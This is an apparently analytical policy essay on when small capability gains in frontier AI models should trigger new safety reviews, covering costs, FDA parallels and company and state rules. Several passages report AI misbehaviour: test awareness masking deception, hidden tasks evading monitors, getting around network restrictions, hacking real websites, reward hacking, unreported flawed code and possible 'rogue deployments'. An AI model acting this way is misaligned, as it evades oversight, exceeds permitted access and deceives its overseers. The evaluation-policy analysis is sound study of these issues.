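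In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A developer can therefore cross a threshold for the pace of progress even when no single model appears to have crossed it.

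METR's estimate also has weaknesses. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying heavily on METR's judgement.

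Staff reports suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. They had given about half that figure for Mythos 5. Even if these estimates were accurate, overall progress could be much slower. Suppose half the time needed to develop a model goes on staff work and half on waiting for training runs. Making the staff work 12 times as fast would then speed up the whole process by only

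1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times

and at six times as fast the figure would be 1.7. The even split is invented, but it shows how a large improvement in the model can add little to the pace of research while something else holds the work up. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, so this may not be much of a brake in practice.

The steady rise in Epoch's index doesn't contradict METR. Epoch AI tracks the best score across companies, whereas METR had Anthropic's scores for three unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that someone using only Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no other change in pace. Epoch's usual pace may also include an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong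 evidence of an acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

A general index is therefore more useful for judging the pace of research than for judging any single model version. A series of gains can be strong evidence that research is accelerating, even if each gain means little by itself, provided the developer records when it finished each model and includes the ones it never released.

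### More able and better behaved

An agent's capabilities matter less if it rarely attempts anything unwanted. Suppose two versions of an agent each attempt a harmful 100-step action in one of every 10,000 tasks, and the older version completes it 37% of the time and the newer one 47%, as in the two-point example. Over a million tasks, each makes 100 attempts, so the older version completes the action 37 times and the newer one 47 times, even though both are equally inclined to attempt it. The newer version would have to make about a fifth fewer attempts to bring its total down to 37.

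Developers also tend to give a more capable agent more work and more access, which can increase the harm even if the rate of unwanted actions falls. For example, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Yet Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as higher than for earlier models, though still very low.

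Opus 4.8 is an example of a small general gain that came with better behaviour. Anthropic found that it took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. It was also more honest when working as an agent and less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. When tested on carrying out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded about as often as Opus 4.7 and much less often than Mythos Preview. In rare cases, it still tried to get around network restrictions to reach a user's goal, but the worst examples were less concerning than those from Mythos Preview.

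If those results carry over to real use, the improvement in behaviour could easily outweigh a gain of 1.4 index points. Whether the results carry over depends on how the model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

### When a model recognises the test

Opus 4.8 mentioned more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. During training, it also reasoned more about how a grader would judge its work. Recognising more tests can make a new version look better behaved when nothing else has changed. Suppose the old version recognises 20% of tests and the new one 40%. Both behave badly in 1% of the tests they take to be real and never in the ones they recognise. The old version would then behave badly in 0.8% of all tests and the new one in 0.6%. That is an apparent improvement of a quarter, but the two versions would behave equally badly in real use.

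Anthropic tried to measure this effect by repeating its alignment tests while suppressing Opus 4.8's internal signs of recognising a test. The model then showed modestly more deception, cooperation with misuse and important omissions, and its written reasoning was less faithful to what it did. The ordinary tests had therefore probably made it look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic found no increase in the most alarming categories, which were attempts by the model to preserve itself or gain power.

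Anthropic also made the tests harder to recognise by using real codebases and, for the first time, real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine the company's safety work. Tests built from real coding sessions were not reliably distinguishable from ordinary use. Based on these results and low rates of concerning behaviour in early internal use, the company concluded that awareness of testing was unlikely to have significantly undermined its overall findings. That seems reasonable for behaviour common enough to appear in such samples, but it is less reassuring about rare behaviour.

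Later events showed how serious the rare cases can be. Anthropic discovered that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had been given access to the open internet by mistake. thezvi reports 141,006 such cases, three of which, or about one in 47,000, involved hacking real websites. At that rate, an audit of 5,000 similar runs would have only about a one in ten chance of including any such incident.

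Auditors are more likely to catch misbehaviour if they create situations that tempt a model into it. Anthropic has since added a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. It acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It also found that the biased reasoning it examined after the incidents had become less common across its released models, so it missed a serious problem even as average behaviour improved. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

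### What the score alone can tell a reviewer

A developer who knows only that a retrained agent scores two points higher can reasonably expect the agent to finish somewhat longer tasks. But Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor on CoBench, so a more capable version can still do worse at a particular kind of work.

A developer can't tell from a general capability score whether autonomy risk went up or down, because the score measures almost nothing about the model's disposition. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8 were both small general gains over their predecessors, but Opus 4.1 reward hacked slightly more often on some tests, while Opus 4.8 took reckless actions much less often.

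How much the uncertainty matters depends on how the developer uses the agent. If a person checks the work every ten steps and can stop anything unwanted, a two-point gain raises the chance of reaching each check without an error from 90% to 93%. If the agent runs for three days with access to the company's training systems, the same gain applies to hundreds of steps that might go unread.

Developers already use agents with little safety margin. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without humans knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). For an agent near that level, even a two-point gain could make such a deployment harder to detect or shut down, so the developer has more reason to check the agent's behaviour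 and monitoring than it would for a weaker agent with the same gain.

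## What it costs to review every version

If a developer gave every version a full review, it would not have to judge which gains matter. A large company can easily afford to run the tests, but expert time is much scarcer than money, and some of the best evidence takes so long to gather that newer models arrive before it is ready.

### The parts of a full review

A full review has five main parts: automated tests, expert red-teaming, trials with human participants, testing by outside organisations and a written judgement on the risk. Prices are easiest to find for automated tests, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects many of these prices. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once each, or about $4,400 per model. Agents' results vary a lot between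 runs, so a reliable comparison might require running each model eight times on each benchmark, which would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

Some tests are more expensive. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and one pass costs about $9,500. Eight passes would cost more than $75,000. Both sums are small beside the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives as the cost of training a leading model. The tests are also fairly quick, because a developer can run many tasks at once. Each PaperBench attempt takes 12 hours, so a developer with enough computers could finish a pass in about a day, plus grading.

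Shorter, cheaper versions of these tests are poorly suited to detecting small gains. Researchers have found that 100 well-chosen questions can estimate a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,000 questions, to within about 2%. That is accurate enough to rank models that differ widely, but the error is as large as a two-point gain. Tests of agents are harder to shorten. Researchers can cut them to between a half and a third of their length, or slightly less, without changing the rankings much, compared with a hundredfold for some question-and-answer tests.

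A developer can save money more safely by keeping the old version's result on every task. If the harness hasn't changed, the developer then has to run only the new version to make a paired comparison.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. It argues for paying this because an ability that is expensive to run today soon becomes cheap, so an expensive test can give early warning of what many more people will be able to do later.

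Developers rarely publish what they pay specialists or trial participants, so the cost can only be estimated roughly. The novice laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues involved 153 people over eight weeks. If each had worked 20 hours a week at $25 an hour, pay would have been $4,000 each, or about $610,000 in total. Laboratory space, materials and supervision would be extra.

A trial would need about 26,000 people in each group to detect the effect of a small upgrade, and would cost more than $200 million in pay alone. A developer can use a trial to learn roughly how much a generation of models helps novices, but it can't run one for every version.

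Outside testing also takes time, because the testers have to learn how a company works before they can judge its evidence. METR's assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. A review of one model could be much shorter, particularly if the testers already knew the company.

The written judgement depends on people checking that the scores mean what they appear to mean. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that errors in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on two of its benchmarks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline customer-service tasks. Someone has to read the records of individual runs to find faults like these, and faster computers don't shorten that work much.

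The slower parts of a review have become more important as models have improved. When it announced a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. Those tests can no longer support a strong argument that a model's risk is low, but they also aren't enough to show that it is high. The company has to look for better evidence in studies that take months.

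### When the evidence arrives after the next model

The novice trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 5.9 points higher on Epoch's index than GPT-5, released the month the trial ended. Anthropic, which supported the trial, gives this delay as one reason such studies leave the level of risk uncertain.

New models come out much faster than trials of this kind can be run. By Epoch AI's count, the lead on its index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI alone released models that set company records in six of the nine months from August 2025 to April 2026.

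A late result can still be useful. The finding that novices struggled with physical laboratory work probably applies to later models too. But the developer has to argue that it does, and the argument gets weaker the more those models differ from the ones in the trial.

Anthropic now plans to publish its broadest analysis every three to six months rather than with each release. This Risk Report covers the risks and safeguards of its deployed models together. At the pace recorded in Epoch's index, the lead would change about two to four times between reports. Such a schedule gives staff time to do the work properly, but the developer still has to decide how to handle each model that arrives in the meantime.

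### Hurried reviews

The clearest evidence that reviewing more often can make reviews worse comes from Anthropic. Its first safety policy called for evaluations every three months, and one round finished three days late. According to Anthropic (2026), the extra days let its teams improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to perform its best in a test. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

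Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so a hurried review is more likely to miss a danger than to report one that doesn't exist. Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model, and it didn't blame the omissions on lack of time.

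This is one company's account of its own missed deadline, and the company had an interest in a looser one. A longer interval also allows more progress between reviews. The best score on Epoch's index is rising by about 14 points a year, or about 3.5 points in three months and seven in six. A better review every six months may still be more useful than a poor one every three, but only if the model doesn't cross a threshold between reviews.

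In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's reasoning model o3, whereas GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They described the testing as less thorough than before, with fewer resources.

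The comparison may exaggerate the decline, because GPT-4's testers had to invent methods that o3's testers could reuse, and people unhappy with a process are more likely to talk to reporters. Also, the reported cause was pressure to keep up with competitors, not a rule that required too many reviews. But if a company gives its testers a fixed number of weeks a year, requiring a full review of every version would leave even less time for each.

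The Holistic Agent Leaderboard paused its evaluations of new models to work on making its results more reliable.

### Costs beyond the budget

A review can delay safety improvements. Claude Opus 4.1 cut cooperation with misuse by a quarter in Anthropic's tests. If an old version gave harmful help 1,000 times a month, each month spent reviewing a similar update would allow 250 cases that the update would have prevented. The developer could release some fixes separately, such as a better filter, but it can't separate improved behaviour from greater capability when both come from the same training.

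Classifiers that detect dangerous requests and answers need even faster updates. Anthropic's 2024 plans for its safeguards included rapidly retraining them whenever someone found a new jailbreak. If each update had to wait weeks for a full review, the jailbreak would keep working in the meantime.

Reviewing small changes also leaves experts less time for large ones. Suppose a team has 24 weeks a year for full reviews, and the company releases 12 versions, three of them major. The team could spend two weeks on each version or eight weeks on each major one. If a two-week review catches 40% of dangerous changes and an eight-week review catches 85%, the better choice depends on how risky the minor versions are.

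If each major version had a 5% chance of containing a dangerous change and each minor one had a 0.2% chance, the team would catch an average of 0.07 dangerous changes a year by treating all versions alike and 0.13 by concentrating on the major ones. Treating them alike becomes the better choice once the chance for a minor version exceeds about 1.9%. These figures are invented, but they show that minor versions have to be much less risky than major ones to justify ignoring them, because there are nine minor versions and only three major ones.

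Reviewing every version also produces more false alarms. Suppose one version in 250 is dangerous, and a review flags half of the dangerous versions and 5% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 versions, the review would flag two of the four dangerous ones and about 50 harmless ones. Staff who had seen 25 false alarms for every real one would be tempted to dismiss the next one. If the developer reviewed only versions with a one in 20 chance of being dangerous, about a third of the alarms would be real.

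A fixed cost per review also takes a much larger share of a small developer's budget. Eight reviews a year at $2 million each would take 80% of a $20 million budget but less than 0.1% of a $20 billion one. Many small developers build models much less capable than the leading ones, and a full review of those models would rarely be worthwhile. The expense would be hardest to justify for developers who make minor changes to a model that someone else has already reviewed.

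Cost also limits independent evaluators. Hugging Face warns that academics, journalists and government safety institutes now often run out of money before they reach technical limits. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each costs more than $150,000. If every new version needed outside testing, a few well-funded organisations would probably do most of it, and the rest of the field would have to trust their results without checking them.

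### What medical device reviews cost

Data on medical devices allow a comparison between reviewing a product against an earlier one and reviewing it on its own. The staff hours, decision times and submission counts below come from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, and the fees come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
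|---|---|---|
| Standard fee from October 2026 | $28,653 | $636,732 |
| Small-business fee from October 2026 | $7,163 | $159,183 |
| Average FDA staff time per review | 104 hours | 2,077 hours |
| Average time to a decision | 139 days | 302 days |
| Submissions received in 2025 | 4,151 | 90 |

(The decision times are for 510(k) submissions from the 2024 fiscal year and premarket applications from 2023. The figures for premarket approval include some major changes to devices already on the market.)

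The 510(k) route takes a twentieth of the staff time but almost half as many days. Much of the delay comes from exchanges between FDA and the manufacturer. FDA decided 99% of the 2024 submissions within 90 days, not counting the time manufacturers took to answer requests for more information. An AI developer reviewing its own model can get answers from colleagues the same day, so its reviews should be much faster. But if a regulator had to approve every version and took 139 days, the wait would be nearly three times the median time a leader stays on top of Epoch's index.

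Waiting times have recently increased. The investment bank BTIG found averages of about 156 days for 510(k) clearance and 599 days for premarket approval in the first half of 2026, although a few unusually slow cases raised the second figure (MedTech Dive, 2026). A BTIG analyst noted that timing matters more to smaller companies, which have to make their money last until they can sell the device. Lower fees for small businesses don't solve that problem. FDA doesn't plan to become much faster. A draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 sets a target of 128 days for 510(k) decisions, falling to 112 (MedTech Dive, 2026).

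If every device got the stricter review, at 2,077 hours each, the 4,151 submissions for 510(k) clearance would need about 4,100 full-time staff, compared with about 210 at the current average. At FDA's average payroll cost of $222,344 per person, those staff would cost over $900 million a year, more than the $683 million FDA spent on the entire device review programme in 2025. This is an upper estimate, because simpler devices would need fewer hours than the ones that now go through premarket approval, but even half as many staff would be nearly ten times the number needed at the current average.

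The FDA doesn't repeat a full review after each change to a high-risk device. In 2025, it spent an average of 28 hours on a minor change that qualified for its quickest procedure and 174 hours on an ordinary significant change. An AI developer that ordered a full review after every two-point gain would be stricter than the FDA is with high-risk devices. The developer would have a better reason to be strict, though, because the effects of retraining a model are harder to confine than those of changing one component of a device.

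### A break-even calculation

Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that a full review costs $2 million and catches half of all dangerous changes, and that each dangerous change it catches would otherwise have caused $1 billion of harm. The review pays for itself if the chance p that a version contains a dangerous change satisfies

p > $2 million/(0.5 × $1 billion) = 0.4%

or one version in 250. If the harm is only $100 million, the chance has to exceed 4%, or one version in 25.

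The result also depends heavily on what counts as a cost or a benefit. Each row below changes one assumption in the $1 billion example.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Staff dismiss half of the correct alarms | 0.8% |
| The next scheduled review would prevent three quarters of the harm anyway | 1.6% |
| The review delays release, at a further cost of $10 million | 2.4% |
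| The developer counts only the tenth of the harm that it would have to pay for | 4% |

The delay costs more than the review itself here, so a developer may save more by testing a new version while engineers prepare it for release than by finding cheaper testers. The last row gives a reason for outside rules, because between 0.4% and 4%, the review is worthwhile for society but not for a developer that considers only its own losses.

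A serious objection is that nobody knows how likely a dangerous change is or how much harm it would do. The probability is hard to estimate from experience because dangerous changes are rare. A developer would have to check about 750 versions thoroughly, and find no dangerous change in any of them, to be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.4%. No developer has a record like that. The harm is even harder to estimate, since one successful biological attack could cost far more than $1 billion. If it cost $100 billion, the break-even chance would fall to 0.004%, and a full review of almost every version might be justified.

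Splitting the probability into two parts helps a little, because experts can argue about each part more usefully than about the combined figure. Eight OpenAI releases after GPT-5 set company records on Epoch's index, and for one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI applied its "High" cybersecurity level for the first time. If one version in eight reaches a new level of danger, and one in 50 such changes would cause $1 billion of harm if nobody noticed, the chance of that harm is 0.25% per version, slightly too low to justify the cost of the review. The one in eight is based on a single case, and the one in 50 is a guess.

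The calculation is therefore too uncertain to settle whether a two-point gain deserves a full review, but it can still help a developer compare versions. If two versions could cause similar harm but one is ten times as likely to contain a dangerous change, that version justifies ten times the spending, however large the harm. A lower price can also justify testing when a dangerous change is less likely. For example, a $36,000 set of automated tests that caught only a tenth of dangerous changes would pay for itself if the chance of such a change were 0.036%, or about one version in 2,800.

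The calculation also makes a developer's assumptions easier to challenge. A company that accepts the $2 million price, the 50% detection rate and the $1 billion of harm, but skips the review because of its cost, is claiming that the chance of a dangerous change is below 0.4%. Its board or a regulator can then ask for evidence of that.

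## Deciding which gains trigger a new review

A developer that releases a version every few weeks can't estimate the chance of a dangerous change from scratch each time, so it needs a rule, written in advance, for which versions get a new review. The largest developers have published such rules, and the European Union and several American states now have their own. These rules differ widely in how they treat a version that scores two points higher with no other known change.

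### The early rules used numbers

The first company policies tied reviews to effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. A model has four times the effective compute of an earlier one if it performs as well as the earlier one would have with four times the training compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic chose a factor of four, and Google DeepMind began in 2024 with a factor of six.

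Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains a detailed version of this rule, which applied when Opus 4.1 came out. Anthropic would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if its results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. A model below the standard needed "no further testing", though the executive responsible for the policy could still order an assessment at their discretion.

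Under this rule, a general gain counted only if it also appeared in the risk-relevant tests. In practice, general and risk-relevant gains were hard to separate, because Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on material relevant to its thresholds and gave coding and science as examples. General benchmarks test largely the same subjects.

The factors were also large compared with a two-point gain. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic gives an example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. If such a year also brings 14 points on Epoch's index, the old triggers convert to index points as follows.

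| Increase in effective compute | Time needed | Gain on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 4.4 points |
| 4 times (Anthropic, 2025) | 7.6 months | 8.8 points |
| 6 times (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 11.4 points |

A two-point gain corresponds to about 1.4 times the effective compute, so it would not have triggered a review under any of the three rules. Under Anthropic's rule, the six-month limit would normally have triggered a review before the compute threshold did, after a gain of about seven points. This conversion from points to compute is very rough, because the ninefold figure is an illustration and Epoch's index also reflects improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic used the time limit to account for those later improvements because it had no way to measure their effect, and it called effective compute an "open research question".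 All three companies have since replaced their numerical factors with words such as "significant" or "material".

### Anthropic's 2026 rule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires Risk Reports every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research.

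The policy doesn't quantify "significantly" or specify whether "capable" means general capability or capability in those three areas. On either reading, a two-point gain over the strongest model already analysed would probably not be enough.

Internal models have a different trigger. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those it has analysed before. This test is based on risk, so a model could meet it through wider access or worse behaviour, without any gain in capability.

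A series of small gains can still avoid setting off the capability trigger. An earlier system card counts as a public analysis, so each card Anthropic publishes raises the level that the next model has to exceed. Each model would at least have some published analysis, and the next Risk Report would cover all of them together.

Risk Reports are supposed to judge the risk that remains after safeguards, not only the change since the previous model, so they are a good check on a chain of comparisons. They must also reconsider whether any decision to use an important new model internally between reports still seems reasonable. But a report can only find a mistake after the company has made it. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", and a calendar-based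 schedule is weakest against that kind of change.

Anthropic had earlier tried using Claude Opus 4.5 as a fixed point of comparison. When it launched the model, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic explains that showing a model was below its threshold for automating research had become difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore wrote a report for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

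Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer treating a general capability gain as sufficient reason for a new analysis. It did so because its tests of the dangerous ability were no longer conclusive. Comparing models against a fixed point also prevents drift, but as models improve, every new frontier model eventually exceeds that point. The rule then requires a report for each one, so the trigger no longer saves the developer any effort.

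### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a ..." and whose risks aren't addressed by the company's existing safeguards report. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and smaller updates if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The word "unexpectedly" is odd because, read literally, it excludes a large gain that OpenAI had planned, although the general condition would still cover that gain if the model might reach a threshold. OpenAI also has to test an update to learn whether its gain is unexpectedly large, but the framework sets no minimum test for updates outside its scope.

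The general condition is better designed, because it depends on the distance to a threshold and on the safeguards in place. GPT-5.2-Codex was just short of OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, so even a slightly more capable successor had a plausible chance of reaching it. Once OpenAI had High safeguards in place, a similar gain would matter only if it brought the model near the next level, "Critical". But somebody has to judge whether reaching a threshold is plausible before the domain evaluations are available.

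According to a footnote, minor versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High level ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This exemption covers fewer versions as OpenAI's main models reach the higher levels.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, it still used the framework to classify GPT-6 Astra, and its *Path to Astra* links to the April 2025 update. By November, it had added another kind of trigger. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released. This rule doesn't depend on measuring a gain, so it avoids the problem of noisy scores. But a review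 could be anything from a short meeting to months of testing, so OpenAI still has to decide how much review a small update needs.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a new assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This comes closer than the other companies' rules to counting a general gain by itself, because the increase in performance need not be in a dangerous domain. Google decides whether a two-point increase is material.

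### The European test for similar models

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest of these rules to the medical-device approach. A developer may treat a new model as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. Models on the market before the code appeared can also serve as references. The developer compares the two models separately on each systemic risk, a large-scale danger such as biological weapons or loss of control.

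The new model has to meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant, quick benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. There must be no known difference in capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it causes no material increase in risk.

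A small gain doesn't automatically end the comparison, but the developer has to explain why the gain is harmless, which is a sensible division of work. Under this approach, a two-point rise on a general index matters less than a rise on a specific benchmark, for example one on laboratory work.

The requirement that all scores be no higher is stricter than it looks. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks. The chance that the new one scores no higher on any of them is about 0.5¹⁰, or one in a thousand. If the developer allows each score to be up to 1.96 standard errors higher, the chance of passing all ten is

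0.975¹⁰ ≈ 78%

so an unchanged model would still fail more than a fifth of the time. A wider margin would fix this but would also let real gains through, especially on small benchmarks with large errors. The permission to disregard minor increases is useful here, as long as the developer explains them from the evidence and doesn't simply dismiss every inconvenient score as noise.

A model that passes can skip some requirements, including evaluation by independent experts. Otherwise, the code has all the main kinds of trigger. A developer must update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use can all undermine that case. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must update the report before releasing the changed model. It must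 also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is about to replace them, or they qualify as similarly safe.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't specify how much modification is substantial, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide this.

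A two-point gain therefore requires a report in California if the developer has written a rule that makes it a trigger. A developer could also avoid or take on the duty to report by choosing whether to present a release as a new model, since the law covers every "new" frontier model regardless of how much better it is.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law and uses much the same trigger. Illinois uses annual audits instead. Models improve so much in a year that an annual audit is better suited to checking whether a developer follows its process than to catching a dangerous version.

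Company policies are becoming closely tied to state laws. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this document is weaker than the company's main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. If a law mainly enforces a company's promises, the company has a reason to promise less in the document the law enforces.

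The table shows how each rule applies to the opening example. For the OpenAI rule, the new version is assumed to count as an update, not as a separate frontier model.

| Rule | What triggers a review or report | A two-point general gain alone | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Four times the effective compute on risk-relevant tests | No | Six months of improvements |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "Significantly more capable" than all models already analysed | Probably not | Three to six months |
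| OpenAI, 2025 | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Only near a threshold | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Unclear | No fixed interval |
| EU Code of Practice | A material change in the case for accepting the risk | Only if risk may rise materially | Six months for the most capable models |
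| California | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Depends on the developer's own definition | Yearly review of the framework |

### Who decides what is significant

Under all the current rules, whether a gain triggers a new review depends on how the developer interprets a word such as "significantly." Anthropic decides whether its own model is significantly more capable. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders settles unclear cases. Both companies are under pressure to release quickly, which they can do if they decide that a gain is not significant.

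Critics have made a similar complaint about what companies promise to do after a trigger. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 structure more sensible than the previous one, but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how much assurance OpenAI must have. A company can therefore comply by reviewing a model and accepting weak evidence.

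When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, told Time magazine that moving away from fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. He was mainly concerned with when a company should stop developing or releasing models, but the concern applies equally to reviews. If nobody has written down how large a gain is too large, staff can accept each one because it is only slightly larger than the last.

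Anthropic argues that fixed criteria go out of date. In 2024 it dropped tests chosen in advance because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and it now says it can't specify far ahead which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its three-month schedule had also led to rushed testing.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good test of this argument. The threshold appears to set a firm number, a doubling of the pace of progress, yet Anthropic revised the wording in April and again in July 2026. The July revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly accelerated research while other factors kept the overall pace steady. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend would then be likely to continue, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

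This history supports Anthropic's view that a number doesn't remove the need for judgement, because someone has to decide what to count. It also supports Painter's worry, because Anthropic was redefining the alarm only months before it told investors that it had met the threshold. The July revision seems reasonable, but outsiders could trust it more easily if someone other than Anthropic had approved it.

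Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an external review of a Risk Report. A third party also reviews the company about once a year, but only for "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That reviewer could establish that someone at Anthropic had decided whether a gain was significant, but not whether the decision was right.

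A full external review is required only when a Risk Report omits important information and covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed the automated-research threshold. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall pace rather than on a particular released model. This makes it unclear how the condition applies. Whether the next report needs an external review may depend on whether Anthropic thinks any model in it has crossed the threshold.

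A law could take some of these decisions away from developers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would also test models and could block a release. This would make the judgement more independent. But lawmakers would still have to define "new frontier model", and if the definition included every retrained version, it would bring back the burden of reviewing everything.

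### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. But GPT-4.1 scored about 55% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, the model it was meant to improve on.

GPT-4.1 would clearly have required a review if the trigger were a gain over its predecessor, but might not have if the trigger were a gain over OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI's reasoning models were stronger on many tasks, and it released one of them, o3, with a system card two days after GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a similar reason, saying that the model offered no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3 in intelligence.

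That was a reasonable argument against repeating expensive tests of dangerous capabilities, but it didn't cover how the model behaved. Within ten days of the release, outside researchers reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after they fine-tuned both on insecure code. The security company SplxAI found that GPT-4.1 also strayed from its instructions and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. These tests were small, and fine-tuning on insecure code is unusual, but comparing GPT-4.1's intelligence with o3's could not have ruled out either problem.

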